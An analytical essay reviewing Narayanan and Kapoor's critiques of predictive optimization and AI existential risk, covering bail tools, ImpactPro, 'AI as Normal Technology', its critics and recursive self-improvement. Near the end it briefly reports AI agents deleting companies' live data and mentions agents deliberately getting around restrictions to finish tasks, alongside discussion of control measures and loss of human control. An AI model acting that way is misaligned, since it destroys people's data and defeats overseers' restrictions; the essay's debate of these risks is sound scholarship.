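Wang and colleagues want developers to show that each new system does no harm, rather than leaving campaigners and journalists to show that it does, as happens now. They argue that vendors sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, so a system that falls short of those claims has no legitimate authority over the people it is used to judge. Their 2023 draft calls the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". They dropped that phrase from the abstract of the published version (Wang et al., 2024), which says that such systems "fail on [their] own terms", but they still describe the systems as illegitimate by default on the project website. The draft, the published version and the website all place the burden of proof on developers.

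The presumption is weaker when little is at stake. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements needs less justification than a court that detains people who have no other court to turn to. For more serious uses, the authors offer a rubric of 27 questions, two to five on each shortcoming. Developers who can't answer them satisfactorily should not go ahead.

An institution that gives up predictive optimization still has to make decisions, and "Against Predictive Optimization" suggests four alternatives. The institution can fix particular faults, for instance by testing the effects of its decisions or by using a simpler model. It can change the conditions that created the need, such as a shortage of places. It can hold a partial lottery, choosing at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which acknowledges that nobody can tell which qualified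 applicant will do best. The paper suggests that this may be unsuitable for bail, where equal treatment matters more. Or the institution can use broad categories, as American states did when they prioritized scarce Covid vaccines by age, occupation and health. People could understand, debate and plan around those rules, but the rules may also have led to more deaths. Narayanan cites a study which argued that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved vastly more lives, though he notes that such a policy would have raised its own moral problems.

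### ImpactPro

ImpactPro, made by the health company Optum, ranks patients by medical risk. Patients above the 97th percentile go straight into an extra-care programme, and other patients above the 55th are referred to their own doctor for consideration.

ImpactPro's main fault was that it predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. If two patients had the same illnesses, but one cost $9,000 last year and the other cost $6,000 because she couldn't get appointments, even a perfect forecast of costs would rank the second patient lower. The usual check of comparing scores with costs would miss the problem, because by that measure the scores looked equally reliable for both races. The disparity appeared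 only when the researchers compared the scores with more direct measures of health.

The paper finds less to object to on the other questions. The only other objection it counts in full is that the data underrepresent people who avoid hospitals or can't afford them. Optum reported an R² of 0.295 for costs, a little better than the best results in the Fragile Families Challenge. Nobody had established that the highest-risk patients gain most from the programme, and earlier preventive care might do more good. Patients can't challenge their scores, although referral to a doctor gives some of them a second chance. The paper's only argument about gaming is that patients have reasons to exaggerate their symptoms.

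The worst of these faults could also be partly fixed. Obermeyer and colleagues identified other targets that would make the scores more comparable between races, and a model trained on one of them would still use machine learning to make predictions about individuals. Wang and colleagues correctly reply that groups with different rates of illness will have different error rates whatever the target, but a hospital choosing between the old target and a better one should still switch. The claim that no design change can easily fix these shortcomings is too strong for this case.

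### Umbrellas and hip replacements

The main theoretical counterargument predates the paper. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some policy problems require only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying it doesn't change the weather.

Kleinberg and colleagues used hip and knee replacement as their policy example. Some patients die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit much from it. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients in the American Medicare programme with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that this gets about 80% of the decisions wrong. But a patient with a one in five chance of dying within the year might reasonably wait, so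 survival alone doesn't make the postponement a mistake. Their better objection is that another patient with the same odds might badly want the operation, and the model doesn't account for that preference. They say they found no real problem in which a prediction alone identifies the best intervention.

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang offered another defence of algorithms by comparing them with the bureaucratic rules they replace. Those rules often have vague goals, nobody tests whether they work, and well-organised groups get their favoured categories added. The rules also tend to be crude, treating a family just below an income threshold quite differently from one just above it. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that a good formula worked out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning on many tasks. Their answer deals with the crudeness but does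 less about lobbying, which they concede is a weakness of categories.

### What happened when institutions used the tools

Field studies give mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Because the programme combined data with advising, we can't tell how much the predictions contributed. In Wisconsin, where schools received dropout risk scores for over a decade, an observational study found weak or no effects on student success. In a large pilot of another tool, caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations of the job-training programme likely to help each unemployed person most.

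For bail, the best evidence is from Kentucky, where a new law required judges to consider risk scores. Judges released more people without requiring money, so the tool probably made them more lenient. The increase was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants. One study traced the difference mainly to geography, because judges in mostly white rural counties changed their habits more. Another found that the increase was still 25% smaller for Black defendants after adjusting for differences between judges. Both studies suggest that a score's effect depends heavily on which judge reads it.

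Even with an accurate risk score, a judge must still decide how much risk justifies jail. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents regarded even short detention as a grave harm. The researchers concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Their result depends on answers about hypothetical choices, but it addresses a question that comparisons of judges with algorithms usually omit.

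### More accuracy or more help?

An institution that offers help can often do more good by helping more people than by improving its predictions. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of their spells of unemployment lasted over a year. The paper's model predicted the length of unemployment with an R² of 0.15. An employment office that screened the 10% of jobseekers at highest predicted risk would find 28% of the long-term cases, and one that screened 25% would find 56%. To find three-quarters of the cases, an office would have to screen about 40%.

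They compare the two ways of improving the system with a ratio:

PAR = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

An office trying to find the worst-off can screen more people or improve its predictions. To compare the two, divide the gain in the share of the worst-off found by screening slightly more people by the gain from an equal step in R², the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains. A ratio above 1 means that extra screening finds more people. The ratio was usually above 1 at the accuracy and capacity typical of such programmes, and it was highest where capacity was scarce. Better prediction mattered more when the model explained almost nothing or almost everything. Because equal steps may have very different costs, an office should expand screening only if its cost, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below the ratio.

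A small decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of the worst-off people than the complex model, which supports Narayanan's old preference for manual scoring. But the analysis doesn't count the harm of flagging the wrong person, so it suits offers of help, not detention.

Waiting for better data can also lead to worse decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) show mathematically that an agency's forecast for each person can improve over time while its ranking of those still in the programme gets worse, because the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to spot, drop out first. This is more likely when risks differ widely between people, and it is a reason to act early on a rough forecast.

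### From prediction to intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor are both among the more than thirty authors of the paper by Liu and colleagues, which grew out of a five-day workshop. It compares two rules for deciding whom to help. If Y(0) is a bad outcome without help, Y(1) is the same outcome with help, and X is what the institution knows about a person, the rules are:

Target by risk: help if E[Y(0) | X] > *t*

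Target by benefit: help if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > *t*

Selecting people by risk and selecting them by expected benefit give the same result only if those at highest risk also gain most. In one American programme of compulsory services for unemployed people, claimants at moderate risk benefited most. Researchers could measure the effect at different levels of risk because some offices had too few places and chose at random among claimants with the same risk score. Part of the effect came from people returning to work around the time the services began, so the measured benefit may partly reflect a wish to avoid them.

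Targeting by benefit is harder because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so an institution needs a trial or strong assumptions about its past decisions. It may also have a moral reason to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when an available action helps everyone who receives it.

This position is softer than Narayanan and Kapoor's in 2023, when they and their co-authors had found no real case of that kind. Better engineering is now one of four recommended paths, alongside questioning whether to predict at all, studying systems in use and governing them properly. Narayanan and Kapoor are only two of more than thirty signatories, which is weak evidence that they changed their minds, but Narayanan's own 2026 chapter also suggests a shift. He wants to combine machine learning with methods for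 measuring cause and effect, and to find hybrids of models and categorical rules. He calls the question of which systems anyone should build at all vitally important but "somewhat blunt". The shift is partly in emphasis, since the 2023 paper had already listed causal methods and hybrids among its alternatives.

Narayanan thinks predictive tools should, for now, support human decision-makers rather than replace them. Keeping humans in charge does not guarantee better predictions. In one study he cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. But judges often override a score for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as a young defendant's lower culpability, and a test of predictive accuracy doesn't account for those reasons.

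## From snake oil to doubts about existential risk

Narayanan's 2019 talk was mostly about software that scores people, but one slide showed a survey in which the American public expected AI to automate all jobs within about ten years. He noted that AI experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) was about 50 years away, and that even experts tended to be "wildly optimistic". He worried that policymakers who expected such an upheaval soon would set the wrong priorities.

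Few people at the leading AI companies would now say 50 years. Watters (2026) reports in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that Joseph Coxon, a researcher who recently resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Narayanan suspected that 50 years was too soon. He may yet be right, since short forecasts can be wrong too, but expert opinion has since moved toward earlier dates.

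Coxon was talking about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale. Narayanan had already called the case for urgent action on it a "tower of fallacies" in a 2023 Semafor interview, *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*. He and Kapoor explained why at length in the fifth chapter of their book.

### The ladder of generality

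Narayanan and Kapoor picture progress toward AGI as a ladder, as Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* explains. People who fear AGI often picture a threshold, and think that once a lab crosses it, AI will rapidly improve itself and escape control. The earliest computing devices did one job each, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers removed the need to build a new machine for every task, and machine learning removed the need to write a new program. With language models such as GPT-4, users don't even have to collect training data, because they can describe the task in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a "serious long-term possibility", but in the book they judged that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet" and said they didn't know how many rungs remained.

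Narayanan and Kapoor see recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, as a continuation of how programming has long advanced. Programmers once wrote in binary code, then built compilers, which translate more readable languages into binary, and used them to write better tools. But they expect AI progress to depend increasingly on slow interaction with the world, because much human knowledge is unwritten and some of it comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials. Companies built prototype self-driving cars quickly, then needed years on public roads to discover the rare situations that cause trouble. One weakness of the comparison with compilers is that a compiler speeds up a programmer who still decides what to build, while the worry about self-improvement is that AI will make those decisions too.

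Narayanan and Kapoor think people misusing AI are a more immediate danger than AI acting alone, and they recommend defences that would help against any attacker. People can already make a pandemic virus in a lab, so they would tighten lab security and keep regulating the components needed to engineer viruses, whether or not AI makes the work easier. On hacking, they point out that attackers have long had automated tools for finding bugs, but developers use the same tools to find the bugs first, and they judge that security has improved on balance. That evidence comes from past tools, though, and a much better one could favour attackers for a while, because software stays vulnerable until someone installs the fix, and many hospitals and small firms run old software.

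Understanding AI called the chapter its favourite part of the book. Another reviewer accepted that current systems were too unreliable to be dangerous in the way people feared, but thought Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided the real concern, which is where the technology is heading. The criticism is only partly fair, since their ladder does describe a direction. But "not very high up" is a judgment about AI's position at one moment, and they offered no way to measure how high it has climbed or how fast it is climbing.

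### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

In July 2024, shortly before the book came out, Narayanan and Kapoor published AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that researchers may forecast whatever they like, but they object to governments acting on the results. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom because of a probability has to be able to justify that probability to them, and they consider three ways it might try.

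One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by around 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as past cases. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

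A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an assumption that a general system needs about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

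Expert judgment is the remaining basis for estimating existential risk. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in forecasting methods, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make them.

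The essay uses a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is not enough to show whom to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below a floor of ε = 0.01, or 1%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by an amount on the order of ε², while luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1. Telling them apart would therefore take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

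This number depends heavily on having the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. So a patient tester could detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks, and the essay is wrong to call the habit undetectable. The essay's other objection is stronger, because skill at judging ordinary unlikely events may not carry over to an event that resembles none of them.

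Small probabilities matter here because the stakes are so large. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people means ten million expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they call "likely to increase x-risk". A reader rightly objected in a comment under the essay that someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated can't be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they ask more of people who favor restrictions because restrictions would limit people's freedom. That is a reason to make those people argue their case, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

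Policymakers can also consider existential risk without trusting a made-up number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence and thinks expert guesses may be the best available, but recommends tools for handling uncertainty other than a single probability.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that gives a general account of how AI will change society. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They don't mean that those effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

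Narayanan and Kapoor trace how a technology moves from the laboratory into wide use. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the book and essays for Jotwell, illustrates the stages with legal work. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product, from the product's wider spread.

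Each step has its own delays. Invention slows down when a system can learn only from experience in the world, as with self-driving cars. Innovation requires a product that works reliably, fits a customer's existing systems and draws on professional knowledge that nobody has written down. Adoption and diffusion take time because people have to change how they work and regulators have to change their rules. Narayanan (2026) gives the example of new medicines in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. Designing a drug faster with AI doesn't shorten its trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

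*AI as Normal Technology* also separates intelligence from power. Prehistoric humans had brains much like ours but little more control over their surroundings than other animals had. People became powerful through tools and accumulated knowledge, and AI is another such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and think the people can stay more powerful. They suggest controls such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system no more access than its task requires. Their argument is weakest where checking an AI's work takes much longer than letting it act, because a company under pressure from competitors then has a reason to skip the checks.

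Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They prefer it to nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, because restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they replied to a critic who shared their view of the economy but thought that cyber and biological risks justified restrictions on what companies may release. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises its three complaints about such measures: they respond to harms that haven't happened, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first complaint would also count against trying to prevent a harm that society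 couldn't recover from. Ohm, who mostly admires the essays, thinks they rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about the few companies that stand to profit.

### Critics of the word "normal"

The essay's best-known rival is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a good record. His 2021 forecast of what AI would be like by 2026 was "eerily accurate" about the technology, though he accepts that it was wrong about the effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that social effects don't follow predictably from technical progress. But his record also gives some support to the other side, because someone who forecast the technology well now expects it to become dangerous.

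Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, replied that AI was already spreading quickly because individual workers were adopting it without waiting for their institutions. The two groups later published a joint statement agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. This narrowed the dispute to how soon such a system might arrive and how much warning there would be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the job market of 2035, but argues that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

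Other critics object mainly to the name. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and asks what is normal about that. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

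Watters, a critic of education technology, objects to "normal" for the opposite reason. She thinks people who predict doom vastly exaggerate what AI can do, and asks what changed between calling AI snake oil and calling it normal, since in her view it still doesn't work as advertised. Part of the answer is that "snake oil" mostly refers to software that predicts people's futures, while the later essay is largely about general-purpose systems. Her deeper complaint is that "normal" implies inevitable progress, and so hides the corporate and military interests that decide which technologies get built. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course. Still, in late 2026 they described efforts to preserve the status quo for its own sake as an obstacle to "technology-enabled societal progress", which is close to the attitude she dislikes.

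### The exception for self-improvement

By 2026 much of the argument was about whether AI could do AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as they would previously have gained in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

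When Anthropic published similar data in September, a chart of how much of its research AI was leading, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. METR's estimate, published in November, is harder to answer this way because it concerns the rate of progress, not the number of tasks. But it relies on benchmark scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor have long thought a poor guide to usefulness.

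Their own evidence comes from an experiment in open-ended research. They gave AI agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers had worked on but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The three authors see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended ones. AI's success in mathematics largely fits this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. It fits less well with Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, and AI's mathematical results since then count against that remark. In September he acknowledged that agents might soon overcome their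 weaknesses in research.

The behavior of AI agents has also become a practical problem, with some deleting companies' live data. Narayanan treats this as a problem of reliability, which his team had found to lag well behind capability. He concluded in the keynote that people should keep control of high-stakes work. His measures cover how consistently an agent performs, how it copes with small changes, whether it can tell when it has failed, and whether anyone can undo the damage. They don't distinguish an agent that makes a mistake from one that deliberately gets around a restriction to finish its task, and safety researchers worry more about the second kind.

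Many of those researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Narayanan told the conference that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI is aligned. He said that accepting that future as inevitable and hoping alignment will make it safe is being "against safety, not for safety". In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani launched STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit that treats alignment as "only one part" of a broad set of defences. The lab plans to measure progress towards AI self-improvement and study how to make institutions more resilient.

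These positions are more conditional than the earlier ones. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan said it was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubted that self-improvement would lead directly to superintelligence. But in September he wrote that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, with AI building its successors unaided, and that regulating this loop would be better than limiting computing power. Two years earlier, he and Kapoor had told governments to reject restrictions on AI development.

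### How much carries over from snake oil?

Narayanan now treats "AGI" much as he treated "AI" in 2019, as one label for several things. He separates self-improvement, humanlike ability, the capacity to transform the economy, and superintelligence, and says none of them implies any of the others. One label was enough when they all seemed distant, but the differences matter more as we get closer. On the economic meaning, he agrees that AGI is already here, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving. The separation is useful but can be taken too far, since self-improvement could make superintelligence much more likely even if it doesn't guarantee it.

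Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof is harder to apply consistently to existential risk. They want the maker of a bail or hiring tool to justify it before anyone uses it, but in the existential risk debate they put the burden on people who want to restrain AI developers. These positions are consistent if the burden falls on whoever would exercise power over others, such as an employer using a risk score or a government imposing a ban. But a company that builds a system it can't reliably control also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and by the same principle it would owe them a justification.

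The evidence about life outcomes doesn't apply directly to existential risk. Nobody can predict a child's school grades from a survey, but that is little evidence of whether a general-purpose system could break into a power company's network, because an intruder learns at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again. Narayanan returns to the limits of prediction in his keynote, where he says that no superintelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead and that a "surprising number of tasks" are similar. If long-range planning in war or politics is one of them, extra intelligence would bring less power than many people fear. But he doesn't show that it is, and a system could do great damage without planning far ahead.

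Distrust of forecasts also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own. They describe decades of gradual change as their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. A median doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes would be, and existential risk concerns those outcomes. Someone could accept their account of slow diffusion as the most likely future and still want protection against a much faster one.
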